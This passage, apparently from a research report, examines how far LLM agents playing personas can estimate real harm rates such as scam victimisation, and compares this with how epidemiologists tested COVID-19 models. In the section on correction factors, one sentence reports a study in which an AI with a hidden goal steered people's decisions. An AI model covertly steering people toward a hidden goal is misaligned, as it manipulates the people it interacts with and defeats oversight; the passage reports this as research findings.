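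The last row covers past plastic use, which a short chat cannot change. People's answers stayed the same, but the agents revised theirs. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the agents are biased towards socially desirable answers. In a scam simulation, this would be a reason to distrust anything an agent reports about its own past behaviour.

The simulated participants exaggerated the human changes by factors ranging from 3.5 for policy support to about 16 for intentions. These factors are unreliable because they come from dividing by human changes close to zero. If people's intentions had risen by 0.014 instead of 0.007, the factor for intentions would be about 8. The experiment does show clearly that a simulation can produce a sizeable effect where people show almost none.

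The ranking of persuasion strategies didn't carry over from synthetic participants to people either. The researchers compared asking people to imagine their future selves, appealing to morality, recommending concrete actions, and letting the chatbot choose its own approach. They expected strategies that worked well on synthetic participants to work well on people. But for self-reported behaviour, the changes in the two groups had a correlation of −0.97, so the order was nearly reversed. A correlation across four strategies is weak evidence, especially when the human differences are tiny, but it doesn't support the idea that agents can at least identify the best message.

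Doudkin and colleagues chose the four strategies from a longer list because synthetic participants rated them the most effective in 15,000 trial runs. Hardly any of the four made a measurable difference with real people. The team never tested the rejected strategies on people, so one of them might have done better.

### Changing one's mind on a forum

A laboratory questionnaire can miss real changes of mind, which people may express only later or not at all. The Reddit forum ChangeMyView records some of these changes. Members post an opinion for others to challenge, and they award a delta (the Greek letter Δ) to any reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same post, but only one earned a delta.

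The researchers showed the replies one at a time to eight language models, each of which played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. They had chosen the pairs so that exactly half of the replies had persuaded people. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, about 54%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178.

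The models made about the same number of errors but of different kinds. The table gives both kinds as a share of all judgements, with the share of replies that each model found persuasive:

| Model and role | Persuaded people but not the model | Persuaded the model but not people | Persuaded the model in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the poster | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the poster | 21.7% | 21.8% | 50.1% |
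| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 20.4% |

A simulation can produce an accurate total while getting many individual cases wrong. MiniMax-M2.5 was persuaded by 50.1% of the replies, almost exactly the human figure, but it was wrong about 43.5% of them.

In the last row, the researchers changed only the model's role. The share of replies counted as persuasive fell from about 80% to 20% when Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite switched from playing the poster to predicting, as an outside observer, whether the reply would change the poster's view. All eight models gave lower rates as observers. Both prompts are reasonable ways to test whether an argument would persuade someone, so a simulated rate can depend heavily on a choice that a paper may mention only in its appendix.

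Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people. Getting similar answers from several models is therefore weaker confirmation of a simulation's results than it seems.

The human data have limits too. The forum's members are unusual in inviting others to change their views, and Chen and colleagues think they are probably younger and more interested in politics than most people. A poster may be persuaded without awarding a delta, so some of the models' apparent errors may be correct. The prompts also contained only the poster's own text, with no persona, and a fuller description of the poster might have helped. A scam victim loses money, while someone who accepts an argument on a forum loses nothing, so these results are evidence about whether models respond to the same arguments as people, and only indirectly about fraud.

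### Why one correction factor is not enough

Researchers cannot correct simulated rates with a single factor, such as halving them, because the error runs in different directions in different comparisons. Agents were far too easy to persuade in the environmental experiment. In the privacy tests, many were so suspicious that they gave false details on an ordinary sign-up page, whether or not it had a privacy policy. On the forum, the direction of the error depended on the model. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Wardens* that an AI with a hidden goal steered 65.4% of people's decisions but only 34.7% of LLM agents' decisions, although the two figures come from different sets of scenarios and models.

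A correction that works for one prompt can make the result for another less accurate. With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the poster, multiplying the simulated rate of 79.6% by about 0.63 gives the human rate of 50%. Applying the same factor to the observer's 20.4% gives 13%, which is even further from 50%, because the observer's rate needs a factor of about 2.5.

The correction factor also changes with the message. Chen and colleagues classified the replies by whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and the models, on average, 24% of the time, so the simulated figure would have to be multiplied by 1.7. This comparison rests on only about 60 replies. Replies that combined all three appeals persuaded people 57% of the time and the models 66%, which requires a factor of 0.87. If scams work similarly, a simulation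 could understate the success of a caller who relies on panic and overstate that of a fake bank employee with a detailed story and impressive credentials. A factor that corrected the average across both would become inaccurate once criminals changed how often they used each approach.

Some of the disagreement might arise because models play everyone as sensible. A sensible person is supposed to become greener after a talk about the climate and to refuse to give a website their real name, so such a model would look gullible in the first test and cautious in the second. If so, we would expect agents to click on fewer phishing emails than people do. But this would not explain why two models playing the same forum posters erred in opposite directions, or why one model's answers changed so much with its role. Even the direction of the error for phishing remains a guess until somebody sends the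 same emails to people and to agents.

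## Why personas distort a rate

Several known biases affect how a language model plays a person. Some make agents too hard to harm, which lowers the estimated harm rate, and others make them too easy to harm, which raises it. A lack of variety among agents can push the rate in either direction, depending on how often people are exposed.

### Answers that are too alike

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that training a language model to predict likely text rewards common views and suppresses rare ones, so the model tends to answer as an "average persona" whoever it is playing. One of their examples is a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses (33, 50 and 66) but much more rarely picked the many other numbers that people try.

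The answers of LLM agents with personas often, but not always, vary less than those of the people they simulate. The largest measurement of this comes from digital twins, which are agents whose personas contain a real person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed these data and found that the twins' standard deviation was typically 63% of the human one. It was 58% and 49% in two other datasets, but 99% in a fourth, an American election survey. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, reports that synthetic respondents make some opinions look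 nearly universal.

When agents vary less than people do, a rare harm from a single exposure looks rarer than it is. Suppose that people's willingness to click follows a bell curve and that everyone above a certain threshold clicks. If 10% of people click, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If agents had the same average but only 63% of the standard deviation, 2% of them would click, because the threshold would be 2.03 of their standard deviations above the average. Under the same assumptions, a harm that affects 1.25% of people would affect 0.02% of the agents. In the extreme case where every agent picks its most probable action, a click with a probability of 10% never happens.

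### The right average and the wrong number of victims

A researcher could notice that the rate per exposure is too low and adjust the agents until their average matches the human one, but the number of victims can still be wrong. In the earlier example, with 20 exposures and an average susceptibility of 2%, the exposures harm 33% of people if everyone is equally susceptible, but 9.9% if a tenth of the population has a susceptibility of 20% and the rest have none.

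Simulated populations probably fall in between. If the average stays at 2% but the spread shrinks to 63% of its original size, the vulnerable tenth has a susceptibility of 0.02 + 0.63 × 0.18, or 13.3%, and everyone else has 0.02 − 0.63 × 0.02, or 0.7%. The table also includes a spread of 87%, the best figure for agents whose personas contain long interviews (discussed below).

| Spread relative to people | Susceptibility of the vulnerable tenth | Susceptibility of everyone else | Harmed at least once in 20 exposures |
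|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 9.9% |
| 87% | 17.7% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 63% | 13.3% | 0.7% | 22% |
| 0% | 2% | 2% | 33% |

At 63%, the simulation has more than twice as many victims as it should, and over half of them come from the group that is immune in reality. (The 63% describes answers to questionnaires. The figure for susceptibility to scams could be higher or lower.)

Adding randomness doesn't solve this. A higher temperature makes an agent's answers vary from run to run, but if every agent has the same 2% chance each time, 33% of them still end up as victims. The differences between agents have to persist. In a survey that asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues found that 61% of the variation around each question's average was stable. Only about a tenth of that stable variation was a general tendency to answer high or low. The rest was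 specific to the question, and the language model recovered only about a tenth of it.

If scams resemble survey questions in this respect, one person may fall for every fake parcel notice and another for every fake invoice, though neither is gullible in general. The two-group population above would be too simple, and a simulation would have to model which scams work on which people.

Fine-tuning (further training on human answers) restores the spread of answers more easily than the match between each twin and the person it simulates. In Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis, it raised the twins' spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the model then captured less than half as much of the question-specific variation as before. Such agents might give a reasonable count of victims if their quirks last from one scam to the next, but they would be a poor guide to who the victims are.

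### Too sensible and too obliging

A language model's training data contains more about fraud than most people ever read, and the model has trouble simulating someone who knows less. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, and their choices were more rational than people's. Two well-known quirks of human choice also disappeared. The twins showed a tendency to stick with a default option in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the famous result was in the training data. A simulated victim may likewise fall for a textbook scam because the training data included accounts of it, rather than because the persona would be deceived.

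This bias also persists when personas are more detailed. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured eight distortions in agents that represent 1,052 American adults. Adding interviews and survey answers to the personas reduced seven of the distortions by about half. The exception was excessive rationality in five games in which people share or entrust real money. With the richest personas, the simulated choices were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and people who repeated the games two weeks later differed from their own first choices by 0.21. This failure matters more for a harm rate than the successes on attitudes do, because entrusting money to a stranger is closer to being defrauded than answering a survey is. If agents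 guard their earnings too well, the simulation will underestimate losses to scammers.

Other tendencies push the rate up. Peng and colleagues' twins were more likely than people to say that others are fair and can be trusted, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Training a model to be helpful may also make it more likely to comply with a scammer's request. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the scam. The model would recognize an obvious fake prize as fraud, but it might cooperate with a plausible message that appears to come from a colleague.

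### People and simulators on the same service tasks

Two studies from early 2026 show how these habits affect a measured rate. Both use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles customer service requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers also had people play the role, with the same tasks and assistant.

The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people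 compared with one another scored 92.7.

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. If we count a failed task as the harm, the harm rate was 36.4% with people and 22.2% with the most favourable simulator, which is about two-fifths too low. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave harm rates that were too low. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or characters gave rates that were too high, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following the instructions.

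A simulator that sounds human doesn't necessarily give a better rate. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for communication style. Yet when Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty, its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 9.6 percentage points, the smallest gap among the 16 simulators in their main results. Different groups of people differed by 8.1 points. So a simulated rate can come close to the human one, but it took human data to show that GPT-4o was the closest.

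In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator affects an assistant's success rate. On 115 retail tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs the assistant succeeded in, from none to all five. The simulated success rate therefore averaged 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but this difference was small because larger errors at individual levels partly cancelled out. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and tasks with a simulated success rate of 60% succeeded 39.0% of the time.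 The weighted average gap across all six levels was 15.1 points.

Selection may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks may have landed in the hardest group through bad luck. Selection can't explain why tasks of moderate difficulty went so much worse with people.

The fit also depended on who the people were. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 in each group:

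| Participants | Tasks completed | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was. Across all ages, speakers of African American Vernacular English completed 39.4% of tasks, compared with 50.6% for speakers of the other dialect. A service that seemed safe in simulation would therefore fail speakers of African American Vernacular English most often, and the simulation would not show this.

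Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who had caused the failure. The customer alone was responsible in 62.2% of the conversations with people but in 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstand instructions or follow only some of them. Many scams rely on exactly such lapses, and a simulation that leaves them out will tend to understate the harm. (The participants in both studies were playing a role too, and real customers with their own money at stake might behave differently again.)

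### Stereotypes and poorly covered groups

Training data contain more text by some groups than by others. When a model has little information, it can rely on generalizations about the group. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins given more than 500 of a person's answers still behaved more like agents given only 14 demographic facts than like the people they represented. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

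In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues asked 193 people and five language models to rate 50 identity groups, such as Black women or White heterosexual men. The models rated marginalized groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. Smith reports that synthetic survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

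In a fraud simulation, this kind of exaggeration could create a false difference between age groups. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' survey, Americans aged 65 and over were defrauded at nearly the same rate as younger adults. If a model plays every pensioner as confused and trusting, the simulation will show far too much fraud among older people. The mistake might hardly show in the overall rate. Tripling the rate in a group that makes up 5% of the population raises the overall rate by only a tenth, if the groups otherwise have equal rates.

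Adding demographic facts to a prompt is therefore not a safe remedy. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers with and without personas, using the US part of the World Values Survey. Personas did not clearly improve the answers overall, and the largest distortions were on a few questions and in small groups. Both models were small by current standards (Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B), and larger ones may do better. Interviews may help more than demographic facts do. In Park and colleagues' data, the gap in accuracy between education groups shrank from 6.9 points with demographic personas to 2.7 with interviews and survey answers. For comparison, the same groups differed by 3.5 points in how consistent people's own answers were over two weeks.

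### When a model writes the personas

Researchers who need thousands of personas often have a language model write them, which can distort the population before the simulation starts. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked each model to describe the person behind each questionnaire. About 99% of GPT-4o's personas were white, 65% were politically centrist, 35% were progressive and 0.1% were conservative. Women made up 26% of GPT-4o's personas and 91% of GPT-3.5's, although both models worked from the same questionnaires.

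When the researchers raised the score for psychoticism (roughly, coldness and disregard for rules) to its maximum, the share of GPT-4o's personas that were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%. A researcher who adds reckless people to a scam simulation could therefore unintentionally change its gender mix, and might then attribute the extra victims to gender.

The effect on a harm rate depends on whether the missing people are more or less susceptible than the rest. Weighting the agents by census data can correct the proportions, but only for groups the sample includes. If conservatives make up 0.1% of 826 personas, there is only one, and no sensible weighting can make it represent every conservative in the country. Drawing the attributes from census or survey data avoids the problem. Letting the model fill in more details can make it worse. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite research in which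 simulated populations drifted further from real outcomes, including election results, as a model generated more of each persona.

### Small changes in wording

Two prompts can describe the same person and still produce different behaviour. Ye and colleagues found that changing the layout shifted cooperation by 76 percentage points. Even informed changes to a prompt can make the simulation less accurate. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the persona for GPT-5-mini to reflect what they had learned about real customers. On 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average error in success rates rose from 18 points to 29. Seshadri and colleagues, however, reduced the error for some of the groups with the worst fit by asking simulated customers to be less polite.

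Survey answers seem to withstand rewording better than conversations do, since a slightly different opening can change the rest of a conversation. When Park and colleagues replaced the interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Peng and colleagues likewise found that a short summary of a person worked about as well as the full set of answers.

Sensitivity to wording has no typical direction, unlike excessive caution or politeness. It adds uncertainty to the rate that running more agents with the same prompt won't reduce. A researcher could measure this uncertainty by writing several equivalent prompts in advance and reporting the range of rates they produce. The range may also change when the provider updates the model. Wu and colleagues cite a study of synthetic survey respondents that got different results in April and July 2023.

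### What long interviews add

The best evidence in favour of simulated people concerns attitudes and experimental effects. Park and colleagues' agents are the best-known example. An AI interviewer talked to each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours, and the transcript became part of the persona. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and answered it again two weeks later. In 2024 the team reported that the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own. The researchers have since repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

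| Method of predicting a person's answers | Accuracy | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Every method's score in the last column looks high because giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75%. A stricter measure is the share of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency that a method closes. Demographic personas close about 5% of it, interviews half, and the combination two-thirds. This is real progress on survey answers, but in the games with real money, the same agents did no better than the average choice.

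Digital twins did less well in Peng and colleagues' studies, which asked about new topics. Their accuracy (one minus the average error as a share of the scale) was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for demographic personas and 73.4% for a model with no information about the person. Within a question, the correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged 0.20. A conventional statistical model needed around 180 people's answers to the same question to match that correlation, so the twins contain some information that would otherwise cost money to collect.

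For a harm rate, the average across everyone matters more than how well each twin matches its human counterpart. The twins' averages differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues consider about as accurate as surveying ten people. Ten people are far too few to estimate a harm that affects 2% of the population, since the sample would usually contain no victims.

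Some later results look better. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built simulated twins of 500 Germans from an existing household survey and predicted their answers to held-out questions with 78.8% accuracy, though this was the best of 60 combinations of model and method. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on individual answers from past experiments, which brought its predictions for unseen studies 36% closer to the real distributions. But Ahn and colleagues found that answers from a model fine-tuned on these data still had only half the spread of human answers.

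### Predicting the effects of experiments

An experiment measures the difference between conditions, so a simulation can predict its result even if it gets the level wrong in each condition. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate American participants in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation was 0.85 in the 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. It remained high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so those predictions can't simply be memorized results.

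The predicted effect sizes were less accurate. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that they were about twice as large as the real ones. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the agents again ranked the effects well, but they typically exaggerated them by a factor of 8.2 with demographic personas and 4.9 with the richest personas. Exaggeration on this scale would make a warning or a training course look much more effective than it is. The warning in Lain and colleagues' experiment cut the click rate from about 10% to a little under 4%, and doubling that drop in percentage points would put the rate below zero.

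Effects that differ between groups are harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A simulation might therefore correctly predict that a warning helps but not whom it helps most.

Most of these experiments recorded survey answers. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) came closer to everyday behaviour by predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. The predictions were 78% accurate, but experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were harder to predict. Correctly predicting an experiment's outcome still doesn't establish how common a behaviour is in the population.

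Anthis and colleagues argued for LLM simulations in 2025 and were optimistic that researchers could overcome problems such as bias and lack of variety. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Anthis suggested that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. Park and colleagues' newer results partly support this for survey answers. But on the service tasks, which are the closest thing here to a test of rates, newer and more capable simulators did not reliably match people more closely.

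## How epidemiology tests its agent-based models

Epidemiologists used simulated populations to advise governments long before LLM agents existed, and they often had to publish estimates before they knew the outcome. Infection and death are harms, so a model that predicts what share of a population will die in a given period is estimating a harm rate. COVID-19 was a severe test of such models because new death counts showed every week how far off each estimate had been.

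### From contacts to deaths

In *Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated how many people COVID-19 could kill in Great Britain and the United States. They used an agent-based model originally built for pandemic influenza. Its later public version is called CovidSim.

Each simulated person lives in a household, may go to a school or workplace, and meets others at random in the wider community. When an infectious person meets someone who can still catch the virus, the virus has some probability of spreading. The chance of infection over several contacts follows the same formula as the chance of harm over repeated exposures to a scam. The model then randomly determines whether an infected person needs a hospital bed or dies, with probabilities that rise with age.

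The inputs come from sources of very different quality:

| Part of the model | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ages and household sizes | Varies by area | Census |
| Schools and workplaces | Varies by area | Data on class sizes, workplace sizes and commuting |
| Places where people catch the virus | About a third each at home, at school or work, and in the community | Contact pattern matches surveys of who meets whom |
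| People infected by each case when nobody is immune (R0) | 2.4 | Early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan |
| Infected people who die | 0.9% | Chinese cases, adjusted for age |
| Critical-care patients who die | 50% | Opinion of clinical experts |
| Households that comply when a member with symptoms should isolate | 70% | Assumption |

The simulated population and its meeting places are based on counts, but the figures for behaviour are partly guesses. Ferguson and colleagues warned that the effect of many measures "depends critically on how people respond", and nobody had been able to observe that response in Britain.

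### Fitting the model to data

Some inputs, such as the date when the virus arrived, are impossible to measure directly, so researchers infer them by calibration. Approximate Bayesian computation does this in three steps:

1. Draw values for the unknown inputs at random from ranges that seem plausible beforehand.
2. Run the simulation with each set of values.
3. Keep the sets whose output comes close enough to the observed data, and discard the rest.

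The spread of the surviving sets shows how much the data leave open. (Economists often use a related method, simulated moments, which searches for the inputs that fit best.)

Suppose an epidemic began with one infection and has now reached about 1,000, but we don't know when it started or how fast it grows. Infections could have doubled every 5 days for 50 days or every 3 days for 30 days, since either gives 1,024. Approximate Bayesian computation keeps both combinations of start date and growth rate because both match today's count. But 15 days from now, the slow epidemic would have about 8,000 infections and the fast one about 33,000. We could distinguish them with a second count from ten days ago, when the slow epidemic would have had 256 infections and the fast one about 100.

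Ferguson and colleagues used a simpler calibration. They adjusted how many infections entered each country until the model reproduced total deaths by 14 March. They assumed that these arrivals doubled every five days, but British cases may have been doubling about every three days at the time. A fraud simulation calibrated to a single annual rate would have a similar weakness, because errors in exposure and susceptibility can offset each other.

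### What CovidSim got right and wrong

Ferguson and colleagues estimated that if nobody took precautions, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Much of this follows from a few inputs. Multiplying Great Britain's population of about 65 million by the 81% infected and the 0.9% fatality rate gives about 470,000 deaths. The fatality rate had a 95% interval from 0.4% to 1.4%. If deaths rise in proportion to it, that uncertainty alone puts the British toll between about 230,000 and 790,000.

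The detailed population matters more for comparing policies. In one set of runs, isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s cut deaths by 49%. When school closures were added to these measures, the total reduction was only 29%.

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran the public code to find out why. In the model, closing schools postponed infections among the young, who then passed the virus to older people once the over-70s had stopped distancing. The researchers also tested whether the cause was children infecting relatives at home, but raising the household infection rate to an extreme level made little difference. Such a test is harder with LLM agents, because a prompt meant to change one habit may change several.

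The University of Cambridge noted that the Imperial team did not publish its code immediately. When it did, the Cambridge neuroscientist Stephen Eglen ran the code and reproduced the findings, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. Rice and colleagues got essentially the same results. Changing only the random numbers moved total deaths by about 5% and the date of the peak by about five days. These checks show that the published figures came from the model, but they don't show whether the model is correct.

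Rice and colleagues had to start CovidSim's epidemic earlier and raise R0 to between 3 and 3.5 to match the actual deaths. They conclude that the model would have forecast well with an R0 of about 3.5. But they chose that value to fit deaths they had already seen, so the match is not an out-of-sample forecast.

Antibody tests offered a separate check, because they also detect people who were infected but never counted as cases. The best fit implied that about 10% of the population had caught the virus in the first wave, but tests in June 2020 found antibodies in only about 5%. The tests may have missed some infections, so the true gap could be smaller. Hospital data would have been just as useful, since the report's main conclusion was about a shortage of intensive-care beds. But in March NHS England had stopped publishing critical-care bed occupancy, so Rice and colleagues could not make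 the comparison.

They also found that a model can include local detail without predicting local outcomes precisely. CovidSim includes every British town, but the timing of a given town's outbreak differed between runs. It was uncertain by months, compared with days for the country as a whole.

### How far uncertainty grows inside the model

CovidSim has 940 inputs. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, measured how much uncertainty about their values affects the model's predictions. Many of the inputs, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the scenarios. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers examined 60 inputs and narrowed these to the 19 with the most influence. They then ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two policies, drawing the 19 values from plausible ranges.

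Just three inputs explained about half of the variance in deaths under the stricter policy and two-thirds under the looser one. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two describe people's behaviour: the effect of social distancing on contacts and the delay before people with symptoms isolate.

Edeling and colleagues also calculated how much the model amplifies uncertainty:

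amplification = average (standard deviation / mean) of the output ÷ average (standard deviation / mean) of the inputs

The inputs had an average standard deviation of 19.5% of their means. The standard deviation of predicted deaths was 61% of the mean under the stricter policy and 39% under the looser one, so the model amplified the uncertainty by factors of 3.1 and 2.0. Ferguson and colleagues had predicted 8,700 total deaths under the stricter policy. The new runs averaged almost twice that, with a small chance of a toll five or six times as high.

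Even these wide ranges did not cover the observed British deaths well. Edeling and colleagues had held R0 fixed within each policy scenario, and it was one of the inputs that Rice and colleagues had to change. The ranges also could not account for errors in the model's structure. The spread between repeated runs of a fraud simulation cannot account for such errors either, because all the runs share one underlying model and one invented platform.

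### Scoring a forecast that admits uncertainty

When forecasters give intervals, the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Coverage alone rewards vagueness, though, since a forecaster who predicts between zero and a million deaths every week will always be right. The interval score therefore also counts the width:

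interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, and α is the probability the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside it (0.5 for a 50% interval, 0.05 for a 95% interval). Lower scores are better. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30. The interval is 20 wide and the outcome falls 10 below it, so the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. If the outcome had been 50, the score would have been 20.

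The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the forecaster's median m, where y is the outcome:

weighted interval score = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

Suppose the forecaster also gave a median of 50 and a 95% interval from 20 to 90. The outcome of 30 lies inside this wider interval, so the interval's score is just its width, 70. The total is (½ × 20 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.025 × 70) / 2.5, or 10.7. A forecaster who had predicted exactly 50, with no uncertainty, would score 20, the difference between 50 and 30. A simulated fraud rate of 11% reported without an interval would likewise be scored on its full difference from the observed rate.

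### Accuracy by horizon, and the gain from combining models

Cramer and colleagues used this score to evaluate forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected them weekly from dozens of teams before the outcomes were known. They compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. One was a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as the previous week, with an uncertainty range based on past changes.

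| Weeks ahead | Baseline's average score | Best model's average score | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 11 |
| 4 | 70.1 | 39.9 | 19 |

Errors grew the further ahead teams forecast, and were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one. But the baseline got worse faster than the good models did, so modelling helped more at four weeks, when last week's count was less informative. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their average error scores were 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one.

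The Hub also combined the submissions into an ensemble. For most of the period, it did this by taking the median of all models at each probability level. Over all horizons, the ensemble's error was 39% below the baseline's. The best single model's error was 37% below, but relying on that model would have required knowing in advance that it would do well. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, compared with 31% for the most overconfident model.

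Combining models works best when their errors differ. The Hub's teams used different methods, data and assumptions, but the language models that Chen and colleagues tested agreed with one another much more than with people. Averaging several LLM simulations would probably remove less error than averaging the Hub's models did.

The ensemble still performed poorly at turning points. It tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some of the waves Cramer and colleagues examined, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

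### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast predicts what will happen, while a scenario projection estimates what would happen under stated conditions, for example if 80% of adults accepted a vaccine. Ferguson and colleagues' *Report 9* is best known for projecting 510,000 deaths in Britain if nobody responded to the virus. The report called that condition unlikely, and Britain went into lockdown soon afterwards. The actual death toll therefore cannot show whether the projection was right, because it occurred under different conditions. The same problem arises whenever a warning about inaction prompts people to act.

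Researchers can still score the scenarios that came close to reality. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, did this for 14 rounds of projections that looked 3 to 12 months ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one uncertainty (such as vaccine uptake) with two about another (such as how easily a new variant spreads). In seven rounds, an unforeseen variant took over, after 22 weeks on average. The researchers discarded the weeks after that point, then kept the scenarios whose assumptions best matched what had happened. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

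The table gives the ensemble's results for the remaining combinations. An error ratio below 1 means the ensemble had a lower error than the alternative.

| Outcome | Coverage of 95% intervals, ensemble | Same, median single model | Error relative to assuming no change | Error relative to 4-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
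| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The projections were much better than assuming nothing would change, but worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which had newer data for most of the period. The ensemble also projected an increase in only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising.

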